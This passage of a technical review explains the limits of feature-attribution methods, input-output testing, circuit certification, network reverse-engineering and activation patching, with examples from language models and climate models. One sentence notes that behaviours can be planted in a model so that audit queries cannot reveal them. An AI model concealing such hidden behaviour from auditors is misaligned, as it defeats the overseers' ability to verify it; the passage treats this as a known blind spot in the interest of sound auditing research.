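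How people resolve disagreements between explanations is more worrying. In a separate study, 25 participants from universities and companies each saw five pairs of explanations for predictions about criminal defendants. When they thought a pair disagreed, they could choose one explanation or say that it depended. They chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and about another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better.

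Choosing an explanation by intuition defeats the purpose of explaining the model, because the accurate explanation will look wrong if the model relies on something it shouldn't.

Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements or no idea how to resolve them, and O'Loughlin and colleagues repeat this figure. It comes from only the 14 people who said they met such disagreements in their own work. Half of them had personal rules of thumb and 36% had no method. The finding is plausible, but 14 answers are too few to support such a precise percentage.

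*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many of the disagreements between methods to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path from the baseline to the actual case, and the distribution of the altered inputs. When two methods disagree, a practitioner can list these choices for each and check whether one of them explains the difference.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, try to remove the disagreement. For methods that score the same kind of effect, they trace it to interactions between inputs and dependence between inputs. The rain model in the previous section shows the first cause. Occlusion gives moist air 16 mm and Shapley values give it 13 mm, because occlusion credits moist air with all of the extra 6 mm from the front, while Shapley values credit it with half. Among days that all have a front, the extra 6 mm no longer has to be divided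 between the two inputs, so both methods give moist air 16 mm. GRANITE automatically searches for a few simple splits of the data that make the methods agree more closely.

On a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, up to three successive splits reduced the disagreement to between 2% and 16% of its original level, depending on the model and the pair of methods. One split separated working days, when rentals peak in the rush hours, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. A user learns more from this split than from a single score for the hour of the day. The approach works best when effects change abruptly, since a smooth interaction may need too many regions for the result to be readable. The paper applies the method to tabular data and leaves images and time-series forecasts for future work.

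*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way for developers to control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree. The resulting model may be easier to explain. But this approach changes the model to suit the methods, so it cannot show which explanation of the original model was right.

Attributions can also disagree when the method stays the same and the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports from 24 datasets that models with the same predictive behaviour can receive substantially different attributions, especially when one consists of decision trees and the other does not. This is a single-author preprint, but the thermometer example shows how such disagreement can happen. An attribution describes one model, so anyone who reads it as a fact about the weather or about borrowers should check whether it holds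 when the model changes.

### Predicting the effect of a change

People often want an attribution so they can predict how changing an input would affect the model's output. For example, a rejected loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would make approval more likely. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing at such questions.

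The proof covers every method with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, the score for an input depends only on that input's own function. For a model of this additive kind, the two properties together fix the score of input *j*:

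φⱼ = *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − (average of *f*ⱼ over the baseline)

The score depends on the function's values at the actual input and the baseline, so it doesn't show whether the function is rising or falling at the actual input.

Suppose two models each take a single input *x*, with an actual value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Model A outputs *x*. Model B outputs 2*x* until *x* reaches 0.75, and then its output falls at the same rate. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so the input gets a score of 1 in both. Yet raising the input slightly above 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. Anyone who guesses the direction from the score has to make the same guess for both models, so they will be wrong about one. A coin toss would be right half the time for each model, and no rule that uses only the score can do better than that on both.

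The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its actual value, that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the family of models is flexible enough to contain pairs like A and B, as ordinary neural networks are. These assumptions are mild, but the result concerns the worst case over all models in the family, so it does not show that SHAP misleads people about most trained models. Someone with good reason to think that training never produces a model like B could infer more from the score. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this objection by also reporting failures on average, in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

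A low score is no safer to interpret than a high one. In the rain model with a moist baseline, moist air has a Shapley value of zero, although the forecast would fall from 16 mm to nothing without it. Shapley values close to zero do not in general show that a feature has no effect, but a study of clinical trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues concluded from such values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the overall survival result.

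The theorem does not apply in some cases. If the model is linear, most attribution methods identify its behaviour correctly. For very small changes to the input, the gradient gives the right answer, which here is 1 for model A and −2 for model B. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered versions of the input and looking at the results. Someone advising the loan applicant could raise the credit score in steps and record each decision. This might take more runs than a single explanation, but it needs only black-box access. The altered applications must still be realistic to avoid the first problem.

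### Comparing methods with an answer key

For most trained models, nobody knows the correct attributions. Researchers can instead generate data from a formula they wrote themselves, so they know how much each input contributed to each output. They then train a network on the data and compare each explanation method's scores with the known contributions.

Antonios Mamalakis and colleagues ran tests of this kind for geoscience in 2022. O'Loughlin and colleagues consider one result a great success for XAI, because the method called input times gradient, which multiplies each input's value by its gradient, matched the known answer with high accuracy. They also cite this work as evidence that different methods can give incompatible explanations of one prediction.

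How well such a success carries over depends on the benchmark's formula. If the output is a sum of inputs multiplied by fixed weights, input times gradient recovers each term exactly. In the rain model, where the two inputs interact, it gives them 16 mm and 6 mm, a total of 22 mm for a forecast of 16 mm. A practitioner should therefore look for a benchmark whose inputs interact and overlap about as much as their own do. An accurate explanation could also score badly, because the answer key describes the formula and the network may have learned something else. The comparison is worth making only if the network reproduces the formula closely.

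Even when the formula behind the data is known, the correct ranking of its inputs is open to dispute. Borgonovo and colleagues reused the simulation with ten weighted inputs to test their restricted methods. Hooker and Mentch had based the theoretical ranking on the weights, so the two correlated inputs should tie with the others that had a weight of 1. Borgonovo and colleagues instead calculated how much error each input's unique information should prevent. At a correlation of 0.9, that value fell from about 0.17 to 0.03 for the correlated pair, just below the value for an input with half their weight. Their methods came close to these values for linear models and neural networks but were less reliable for forests. Both rankings are correct for the same formula, but a method that reproduces one would fail a test based on the other.

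Not all newer benchmarks measure accuracy. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines how the choice of perturbation affects attributions for models that detect floods in satellite radar images. It treats strong disagreement between methods as a warning that a single explanation needs further checks, but adds that methods can agree closely and all be wrong.

Without an answer key, researchers can at least test for properties that a good explanation should have. Philine Bommer and colleagues (2023) brought five of these to climate science:

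- Robustness means that a tiny change to the input does not produce a very different explanation.
- Faithfulness means that changing the inputs with the highest scores changes the prediction most.
- Randomisation tests whether the explanation changes when the experimenter scrambles the network's weights or asks about a different output, as it should.
- Complexity measures how many inputs share the credit, on the view that an explanation with fewer is easier to use.
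- Localisation measures whether the high scores fall in the region where an expert expects them.

These tests can rule out a bad method. An explanation that stays the same after someone scrambles the weights cannot be about what the network learned. But the properties can conflict. A faithfulness test that blanks out inputs may also create unrealistic cases, and a localisation test gives high scores to explanations that match what the expert already believed. O'Loughlin and colleagues object that the scores provide only a second-order statistical understanding. The scores describe how an explanation method behaves, and the method describes only how the model's outputs relate to its inputs.

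### Summary statistics and precise questions

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a more basic criticism in 2019, arguing that many methods that claim to explain a model compute "useful summary statistics of predictions". These statistics show how predictions vary with the inputs, but may not show how the model arrived at those predictions. She advised building interpretable models from the start, using knowledge of the field, instead of explaining black boxes afterward. She does not reject measuring the importance of inputs, though, since she helped develop the restricted permutations described above.

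Bordt and colleagues accept the description, since they treat explanations as statistics of a function, but they reject the complaint. A mean doesn't reveal how the data came about either, but people use it because they know what question it answers. For Bordt and colleagues, an explanation needs an interpretation, meaning a clear link between the mathematics and a question a person might ask.

One way to establish such a link is to show that independent attempts to formalise an idea agree, as in the 1930s, when several very different definitions of a computable function turned out to be equivalent. Attempts to formalise "importance" have diverged, so Bordt and colleagues defend only some explanations. These include counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction, and anchors, which describe a set of similar cases that should all receive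 the same prediction. In both cases the user can tell what the explanation covers. For instance, a counterfactual for one loan applicant need not hold for the next.

This defence seems right but incomplete. It fits the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, who also conclude that users should first define the task. It doesn't answer Rudin's question about how the model reached its prediction, because no summary of inputs and outputs was designed to do that. A clear definition doesn't prevent misuse either. Bordt and colleagues point out that scientists regularly misread p-values, which are precisely defined.

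A common misuse is to generalise from one explanation. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, studied a language model that judged whether film reviews were positive, and found that patterns suggested by one review did not hold reliably across others. In that review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48 and "for" had a score close to zero, which suggested that the model gives strongly positive words high scores and ignores function words. They tested the first pattern on many reviews, using the rule that any word more positive than "memorable" has a score of at least 0.48. The rule held 3.1% of the time. To make it hold 90% of the time, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which is too wide to be informative. More than a third of the function words had non-negligible scores.

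Zhou and colleagues propose testing such a rule like any other prediction. The investigator states which inputs the rule applies to and what range of scores it predicts, then tests it on explanations that were not used to write it. Three numbers describe the result: the share of inputs the rule covers, how often it holds, and how narrow its range is. A wider range makes a rule hold more often but also makes it less informative, so an investigator can make almost any rule look good by reporting only how often it holds.

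## What input-output tests cannot settle, however many are run

An investigator who doubts the result of an input-output test can usually run more tests, which helps if the earlier ones missed the inputs on which the model misbehaves (a problem of coverage). But no number of tests can distinguish two models that give the same output for every input and work differently inside (a problem of equivalence).

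### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model passes all 3,000 tests on randomly drawn inputs. If it fails on a fraction *p* of such inputs, its chance of passing every test is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.001. A higher failure rate would make that chance smaller, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For *n* tests without a failure, the 95% bound is roughly 3/*n*.

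Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how people use the model. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day could meet this bound and still fail a thousand times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Forecasts for 3,000 consecutive days count as fewer than 3,000 independent tests, since one day's weather resembles the next day's.

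The bound covers only the average failure rate on inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose the model always fails on one kind of input, which makes up one in 10,000 of the inputs the tester draws from. Then 3,000 random tests have a 74% chance of including none of that kind. If that kind makes up 2% of inputs after release, the model's failure rate will be 20 times the bound. The model *g* with two thermometers in the previous section is a more extreme case, since it passes any number of tests while both thermometers work, but its output is badly wrong when one breaks.

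A tester who suspects that a rare kind of input causes failures can draw tests from that kind alone. If the model passes 300 of them, that bounds its failure rate on that kind at about 1%, but somebody has to think of the kind first. People can also plant behaviours in a model that queries cannot reveal. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists such behaviours among the known blind spots of audits.

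### Two formulas that always agree

Equivalence is easiest to see in a pair of simple devices. Both take three numbers. One adds *b* and *c* and multiplies the sum by *a*. The other multiplies *a* by *b*, multiplies *a* by *c*, and adds the two products:

*a*(*b* + *c*)  and  *ab* + *ac*

One device computes *a*(*b* + *c*) and another computes *ab* + *ac*. With *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 5, the first calculates 2 × 8 and the second calculates 6 + 10, so both give 16. The two formulas are algebraically equal, so the devices agree on every other input too, and even a complete list of inputs and outputs would not show which device produced it.

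Attributions such as Shapley values and gradients can't distinguish the two devices either, because they depend only on the function and the chosen baseline. The gradient for *a*, for example, is *b* + *c* = 8 in both.

Suppose a fault halves the output of one multiplier. The device that computes *a*(*b* + *c*) has only one multiplier, so its answer falls from 16 to 8. In the other device, a fault in the multiplier for *ab* changes the answer to 3 + 10 = 13. Anyone who wants to predict the effect of such a fault has to know which device they have. They could find out by reading one intermediate value, since the sum *b* + *c* = 8 appears only in the first device.

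In practice, a tester might also notice that the device with two multipliers takes longer, or that rounding makes the last digits differ. These clues come from measuring more than the mathematical function, so anyone who claims that two systems are equivalent has to specify which measurements the claim covers.

### Machines and minds that mimic each other

Edward Moore studied the problem for simple machines in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. Each input moves it from one state to another, and each state produces an output. The experimenter can choose the inputs and watch the outputs but cannot open the machine.

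A lamp that switches between on and off at every press needs only two states. A machine with four states can do the same by counting presses in cycles of four and lighting the lamp after the first and third. No sequence of presses can distinguish the two machines. Moore showed that states that no experiment can distinguish can be merged, and that the smallest machine with a given behaviour is essentially unique. An experimenter can therefore hope to find the smallest machine that fits, but cannot learn from input-output tests whether the real one has more states.

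Moore also proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, there is another machine that would have given the same results but that a further experiment could distinguish from it. For example, a lamp that sticks after its thousandth press passes every test that stops earlier. Knowing the machine's size removes this difficulty. If two states of a machine with *n* states differ in behaviour at all, some sequence of at most *n* − 1 inputs will reveal the difference.

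Psychologists met the same problem with people, whom they mostly study from outside. In the 1970s they disagreed about whether people store mental images in a form more like pictures or more like descriptions. John Anderson argued in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that behaviour could not settle this, because theories that assume different forms of storage can predict the same behaviour if they also assume different processes. For example, people take longer to imagine an object turned through a larger angle. This suggests that they rotate a mental picture, but a mind that stored the object's angle as a number and updated it in small steps would show the same delay. Anderson thought that only decisive physiological evidence could settle the question.

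In the early 1970s, James Townsend showed that a serial search, which compares one item at a time, and a parallel search, which compares several at once, can produce the same distribution of response times. When people check whether an item is on a list they have memorised, their response time rises steadily with the length of the list, which suggests a serial search. Suppose each comparison at full speed takes an exponentially distributed time that averages 40 milliseconds, so a serial search of four items averages 160. A parallel search could instead start on all four items at once, each at a quarter of full speed. The first comparison would finish after 40 milliseconds on average, its capacity would pass to the other three, the next would finish after another 40 milliseconds on average, and so on. The total would again average 160 milliseconds and have the same distribution, so collecting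 more of these response times would never show which search people use.

Townsend argued in 1990 that researchers can and should distinguish serial from parallel processing, using experiments designed around the points where the two differ.

### How much evidence a claim about the inside needs

In their preprint, He and colleagues turn this into a calculation that an experimenter can make in advance. They consider claims about a mechanism, meaning the probabilities with which a system moves from each internal state to the next. An experiment is a choice of which states to prepare, which parts to record and where to intervene. A claim is certifiable if some rule can establish it from a finite number of trials while keeping the chance of wrongly asserting it below a chosen level α, whatever the true mechanism is.

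The answer depends on how far the actual mechanism is from the nearest one that would make the claim false. He and colleagues measure this as an information distance:

*D* = max over *w* [ min over rivals ( Σ *w*ₐ KL(*P*ₐ ‖ *Q*ₐ) ) ]

*a* is a kind of trial, and *w*ₐ is the share of trials of that kind. *P*ₐ is the probability distribution of the trial's outcomes under the actual mechanism, and *Q*ₐ is the distribution under a rival mechanism that makes the claim false. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the observed outcome's probability under the actual mechanism and its probability under the rival. The minimum corresponds to the rival that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum corresponds to the best division of the trials.

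If *D* is above zero, the claim is certifiable, and a rule that is sure to establish it needs at least ln(1/α)/*D* trials on average. Suppose one part of a model is on in 90% of trials but would be on in only 50% under the nearest rival. Each recording of that part then provides about 0.37 units of information, so at α = 0.05 the experimenter needs at least 3.0/0.37, or about eight, trials on average. If the part would be on equally often under the actual mechanism and the rival, *D* is zero and the data look the same. A rule that rarely makes the claim when the rival is true then also rarely makes it when the claim is true, however many trials are run.

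The same formula gives the coverage bound of 3,000 tests found earlier. If a model never fails, the nearest alternative that would violate the claim "it fails on less than 0.1% of inputs" is a model that fails on exactly 0.1%. Each test without a failure provides about 0.001 units of information against that alternative. When coverage is poor, the distance is small but not zero, so more tests or better-chosen ones can make up for it. The distance between the two formulas, however, is zero in any experiment that only supplies inputs and reads outputs.

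Their main example is a pair of small networks whose units are either on or off. In the recurrent network, each of four units reads the other three and should turn on if an odd number of them are on. The units follow this rule with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The other network is a chain in which each unit after the first copies the one before it with a probability of about 0.697. In both networks, the experimenter sets the first unit and reads an output two updates later, from that same unit in the recurrent network and from the third unit in the chain.

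In the recurrent network, the first unit's starting value reaches the output by three routes, one through each of the other units. Every other starting value arrives by two routes and cancels out, because counting a value twice does not change whether the total is odd or even. The output therefore equals the input unless an odd number of errors occurred. In the chain, the signal is copied twice, with a chance of error each time. He and colleagues chose the error rates so that the output matches the input with a probability of about 0.578 in both systems.

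The networks differ in integrated information, a quantity that depends on how a system's units are wired together. It is zero if cutting some part off from the rest makes no difference. The chain's value is therefore zero, because its first unit receives no signals, while the recurrent network's is 0.28 bits. Repeated trials of this input and this output cannot establish that the recurrent network's value is above zero, however many are run. But recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, even with a sensor that misreads one trial in ten. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

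The two networks match only at a delay of two updates. After one update or three, the probabilities of their corresponding outputs differ. The pair therefore shows that one particular experiment cannot distinguish the networks, but not that every black-box experiment would fail. He and colleagues also prove a more general result: for any recurrent network of this type and any single delay the experimenter chooses, there is a feed-forward network that matches it at that delay. The feed-forward network contains a separate copy of the recurrent network for each time step. They add that a different delay, recording or intervention breaks every equivalence they constructed, much as Townsend had argued about serial and parallel search.

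Partial access to a network's internals can also be insufficient. If the experimenter records only three of the four units, and only after one update, networks whose integrated information differs by up to 1.13 bits can produce identical data. Any valid 95% interval for integrated information must therefore be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, although the largest possible value is 1.21 bits. When two units of a five-unit network are hidden, even long recordings reveal only the product of those two units' reliabilities. A single intervention on one of the hidden units distinguishes cases that the recordings cannot.

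A claim can also take many tests to establish even when it is true by a wide margin, because some quantities jump when the mechanism changes slightly. When all four units are equally reliable, at about 82%, the integrated information is 1.13 bits, but making one unit very slightly less reliable drops it to 0.33. Near such a jump, the actual mechanism is almost indistinguishable from one with a very different value. Halving the distance to the jump roughly quadruples the number of tests needed to certify the claim.

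### Equal accuracy, different circuits

He and colleagues then looked for the same problem in trained networks. They measured circuits by activation patching, which replaces the values of some components in one run with their values from another run. A patch succeeds if the answer changes to the one appropriate to the other run. They defined a network's circuit size as the smallest number of components whose patches succeed more than 90% of the time.

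Researchers trained 30 small recurrent networks to read a sequence of six zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but their circuits differed in size: ten networks had a circuit of size two, nineteen had one of size three, and one had one of size four. Only 64 such sequences exist, so the researchers could test every one, and untested inputs cannot explain the difference in circuit size.

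The language models in the study show something similar but less exact. Their task was to complete a sentence with the right person's name. If Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, the answer should be Mary. The components were attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random starting point, each needed two. Their accuracy was similar but ranged from 98.9% to 99.8%, so they did not compute identical functions.

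The circuit sizes also depend on the threshold. The best three heads in GPT-2 small succeeded 90.5% of the time, and the best pair in one of the other models succeeded 90.7% of the time. Raising the threshold to 95% makes both circuits larger, even though the models are unchanged. A report of a circuit's size should therefore include the threshold and how close the best set of components came to it. The finding that equally accurate networks work differently is more secure than any single size.

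Finally, the researchers tested whether they could predict how many interventions it would take to certify such claims for models without a table of exact answers. They used seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and three tasks, in 16 combinations. For each combination, they searched for small sets of heads, ran a pilot, and recorded claims of the form "at most this many heads suffice" and the expected number of interventions. They then ran new interventions until the evidence was strong enough or the budget ran out. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of the counts fell within the predicted range.

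The researchers audited only claims that the pilots had already suggested were true and that they expected to have the resources to test, so this success rate does not show that claims about circuits are usually true. The more informative result is that the pilots gave good estimates of the resources the audits would need. Every certified set of heads also passed the threshold on a separate sample, which is a useful check because the 5% error level applies to each claim individually, not to all 220 together.

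The certificates from He and colleagues also avoid an error that is easy to make with ordinary estimates. If a researcher tries many sets of heads on the same prompts and reports the best, some sets will pass the threshold by luck. In the GPT-2 experiments, this practice produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates produced none in 3,600 audits.

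The number of trials needed also depends on the wording of the claim. To show that three heads suffice, a researcher needs to find only one set of three that works, which often took a few hundred trials. To show that no pair suffices, they have to rule out every pair in the model, which took between 100,000 and 330,000 trials. Where the researchers did both, they could establish exactly how many heads were needed. Three models from one family recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the middle-sized one needed exactly two heads and the smaller and larger ones exactly three.

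### When queries do reveal the network

Queries can still often reveal what is inside a model if the investigator knows what type of network it is. Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved this in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* for fully connected networks whose nodes use ReLU, a common function that turns negative sums into zero. The investigator does not need to know the number of layers or nodes in advance.

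The method works because the output of such a network is made of flat pieces, like a folded sheet of paper. A crease appears wherever a node switches on or off. For example, a first-layer node that computes ReLU(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 4) switches along the straight line *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = 4, so anyone who finds the crease can read off the ratios of the node's weights and bias. To find creases, the algorithm queries points along a long line through the input space and narrows in on the places where the slope changes. It then searches around each one to find the crease's direction.

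A crease from a first-layer node runs straight across the whole input space, while one from a deeper node bends where it crosses the crease of a node in an earlier layer, because the earlier node switches on or off there. The algorithm therefore checks points far along each crease to see whether it stays straight. It uses the straight creases to find the number of nodes in the first layer and their weights. It then follows the others to their bends and calculates the weight between two nodes from the size of each bend. Repeating this recovers the network layer by layer.

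Even a perfect recovery leaves some choices open. Doubling a node's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights does not change the output:

ReLU(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 4) = ½ ReLU(2*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 8)

Changing the order of the nodes within a layer doesn't change the network's outputs either. Rolnick and Körding therefore say that they recover a network up to scaling and permutation. These differences are harmless for most purposes, because each node still has a counterpart with the same role.

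This result is consistent with the example of the two formulas. If a tester knows that a device contains only one multiplier and one adder, its outputs are enough to show that it computes *a*(*b* + *c*) by adding before it multiplies. Knowing the type of network also excludes most of the mechanisms that could have produced the same function. Some ambiguity can still remain. If one node is always off whenever a node in the next layer is on, a small change to the weight between them does not affect the output, so no query can determine that weight.

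The proof covers networks of any depth, with some exceptions, but the experiments were small. Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers and the second layer of two-layer networks, though they sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights. *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, says that the method needed a substantial number of queries and did not recover the exact architecture. This criticism applies more to the experiments than to the theorem. The method also needs precise outputs, so a network's owner can defeat it by adding noise to them.

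A less ambitious goal is to identify the function a network computes, but not its weights. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proved that finitely many queries are enough for a known family of networks built from smooth functions such as tanh. If the family has *q* adjustable parameters, then for almost any choice of 2*q* + 1 inputs, any two members that agree on those inputs agree on every input, much as two points determine a straight line. Within such a family, a finite test can overcome the coverage problem completely.

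The guarantee fails for ReLU networks because they can have sharp corners. Consider a network with one input and three hidden nodes:

*h*(*x*) = ReLU(*x* − 0.4) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 0.5) + ReLU(*x* − 0.6)

Suppose a network's output is zero everywhere except for inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, where it rises to a peak of 0.1 and falls again. If none of the test inputs lies in that range, the network looks the same as one that always outputs zero. For any finite set of inputs chosen in advance, a narrow enough peak fits between them. Adaptive searches can also miss a narrow peak. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm, for example, can step over one because it begins by comparing slopes between widely spaced points.

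For ReLU networks, Sarangi and colleagues therefore offer an approximate guarantee. Given enough random inputs, any network in the family that agrees with the target on all of them is probably close to it on average over inputs drawn the same way. Like the bound from 3,000 clean tests, this guarantee covers typical inputs and allows large errors on rare ones.

Reading the hidden layers reduces the number of test inputs needed. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 nodes and 100 outputs has 30,300 weights and biases, so the theorem for smooth networks requires 60,601 test inputs if the investigator sees only the outputs. If they can also read every node, 101 test inputs are enough. They then know the values entering and leaving each layer, so they can undo the smooth function and solve linear equations for the weights. This gives the weights themselves for almost all such networks,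 provided that different sums always give a node different values, as they do with tanh.

Sarangi and colleagues also tested whether hidden readings help in practice by training a system to predict other networks' test accuracy from their responses to a set of inputs. On networks trained to recognise house numbers, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.957 with hidden readings and 0.873 for an earlier method that used only outputs. On four other sets of image classifiers, the improvement was only about 0.01, so outputs alone were nearly as good for this purpose.

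These theorems describe a situation very different from typing questions into a commercial chatbot. For a model with 7.6 billion parameters, the formula 2*q* + 1 gives about 15 billion queries. The theorem also assumes that the investigator can send arbitrary numbers as inputs and read exact numbers as outputs, while a chatbot's user sends and receives words. And it shows only that the answers determine the function within the family, not that anyone could work it out from them in a reasonable time.

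An investigator who recovered a network's weights from input-output tests would have internal access to a copy of the network, but would still have to find out what each part does.

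## Testing a model by changing its parts

An investigator with internal access can change one of a model's components while keeping its inputs the same. If the output changes as a claim about the component predicts, the investigator has evidence about how the model works inside. Climate modellers usually do this by replacing the results of a whole sub-model, while neural network researchers often do it by changing a few numbers partway through a calculation.

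### The procedure

The investigator first names a component and states what it is supposed to do, specifically enough that the claim could turn out false. For example, the claim that an attention head passes on the name of the person who receives a drink predicts that changing the head's value will change the name in the answer and little else. Almost any result would fit the vaguer claim that the head helps with grammar. Claims about what a component does usually start from a correlation, such as a unit being active whenever a generated picture contains a tree, but this correlation doesn't show that the unit helps draw the tree.

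The investigator then chooses what to replace the component's output with. Ablation sets the output to zero or another neutral value, such as its average over many inputs. Zero and the average can give different results. Suppose a component's output averages 10 and is 12 on the present input. Setting it to zero also removes the constant 10 that later parts of the model depend on, so the model may break for reasons unrelated to this input. Setting it to 10 removes only the difference of 2 that is specific to this input.

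Activation patching replaces a component's value with its value from another run of the same model, which shows whether the component carries the difference between the two inputs. Climate modellers can replace a component's output with observations of the process it simulates, which shows how much of an error comes from that component. They can also replace the component with an older version, which is how modellers found a fault in CESM2.

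Before changing a component, the investigator should write down the expected effect, including what should stay the same. During the run, values computed before the component do not change, and those computed after it respond to the new value.

Researchers need to compare the result with matched controls, because disturbing any part of a network may make it perform worse. Good controls are components of the same kind, in the same layer and about equally active, changed by the same amount. If switching off 20 randomly chosen units does as much damage as switching off the 20 units under study, the experiment provides no evidence that the units under study have a special role.

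Finally, the investigator varies the strength of the change. If a component controls how intense a storm is, a larger change should have a larger effect. This pattern can hold only up to a point, because a large enough change gives the later layers values unlike any they received in training.

Changing a part of a trained model without retraining it tests what that part does in that model. If researchers replace a part and then retrain the model, as FourCastNet's developers did, they are testing a design, because all the other parts can adapt to the change.

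### Restoring a score by patching

The language model should finish the earlier sentence about Mary and John in the shop with "Mary", because John gives the drink. In an altered prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer should be "John". The score is how strongly the model prefers "Mary" over "John". It might be 3 on the original prompt and −1 on the altered one.

The investigator runs the altered prompt again, but replaces one attention head's value with its value from the original run. The score rises from −1 to 2. The head has therefore restored this share of the difference between the prompts:

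(patched − altered) / (original − altered) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%

A share near zero would mean that the head carries little of the difference, at least by itself. The share can be negative if the patch pushes the score the wrong way, or above 100% if it overshoots. It is unreliable when the two prompts have similar scores. If they scored 3 and 2.8, a random change of 0.1 would look like 50% restoration.

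The altered prompt determines what the test can detect. Both prompts here need a person's name at the end, so a head that leads the model to produce a name has much the same output in both runs, and patching it changes almost nothing. This doesn't show that the model could do without the head. To test that, the investigator would need an altered prompt that calls for another kind of word at the end.

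### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

Putting the original value into the altered run tests sufficiency, meaning whether this one part can restore the behaviour while the rest of the model starts from the other prompt. To test necessity, the investigator puts the altered value into the original run. If the score then falls only from 3 to 2, removing the head's original value has lowered the score by 1 point out of 4, or 25%, even though supplying that value restored 75%.

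Removing an important component from a network can make it seem unimportant if another component can do the same job. For example, an alarm with two smoke detectors, either of which can set it off, still works when one is broken, so each detector is sufficient but neither is necessary. Components can also be necessary without being sufficient, like the keys to a safe that opens only when two people turn theirs.

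"This head is responsible for the name" could be a claim about sufficiency or about necessity, so a report should state which test supports it. He and colleagues certified that three heads suffice for this task in GPT-2 small. To conclude that the model also needs a particular head, one would have to remove that head.

Sufficiency always depends on the rest of the model. The patched head restored 75% of the score in a run where the other components were still processing a sentence about the same two people in the same shop. This result doesn't show what the head would do in a run on an unrelated text.

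### Replacing simulated clouds with observed ones

In the early 1990s, modellers wanted to know whether their atmospheric models were ready to be joined to ocean models. An atmospheric model running alone takes the sea surface temperature as given and calculates how much heat enters the ocean at each latitude. It does not simulate ocean currents. But if the ocean is neither warming nor cooling in the long run, currents must carry heat away from wherever it enters and towards wherever it leaves, so the modeller can calculate the flow that the model implies. Gleckler (2004), in *On the Sensitivity of Atmospheric Model Implied Ocean Heat Transport*, gives the formula for the northward flow across latitude φ:

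*T*(φ) = 2π*a*² ∫ [*N*(φ′) − α] cos φ′ dφ′

The integral runs from the South Pole to latitude φ, and *a* is the Earth's radius. The net heat entering the ocean at each latitude, *N*, is the sum of sunlight, infrared radiation, evaporation and direct warming by the air. Subtracting α, the average of *N* over the whole ocean, ensures that no heat is left over at the North Pole. Any surplus heat that enters the ocean south of a given latitude must cross that latitude northwards.

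Gleckler, Randall and colleagues (1995), in *Cloud-radiative effects on implied oceanic energy transports*, made this calculation for fifteen atmospheric models. The simulated heat fluxes were mostly within the very large uncertainty of the observations. Yet many models had the error mentioned in the first section. In the middle latitudes of the Southern Hemisphere, their implied ocean heat flow ran towards the equator, while most observations suggest that it runs towards the pole.

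O'Loughlin and colleagues recount that the team already suspected clouds, because earlier work had shown that models differed considerably on how clouds affect the Earth's radiation. The team replaced each model's figures for the sunlight that clouds reflect with satellite measurements and calculated the ocean flow again. In most of the models the flow turned southward, which is the correct direction. Clouds in many of the models had been reflecting too much sunlight in the low latitudes, so too little heat entered the tropical ocean.

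The team corrected the models' output after the fact and did not run the models again. In a new run with better clouds, the extra sunshine would also have altered the winds, rain and evaporation, and these changes could have strengthened or cancelled the correction. The result shows that the cloud error was big enough to account for the wrong direction, but it doesn't show how the models would have behaved with realistic clouds.

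Later work identified excess evaporation as a second possible cause. Gleckler describes a 1998 study by James Hack, who compared two versions of one American model and found that its implied ocean heat flow had improved largely because tropical evaporation had decreased. Evaporation cools the sea, so too much of it has the same effect on the ocean's heat as too little sunlight. In *Implied Ocean Heat Transports in Recent AGCM Simulations*, Gleckler and Taylor then replaced each quantity with observations in a newer set of models. Using either observed sunlight at the sea surface or observed evaporation gave a poleward heat flow in both hemispheres.

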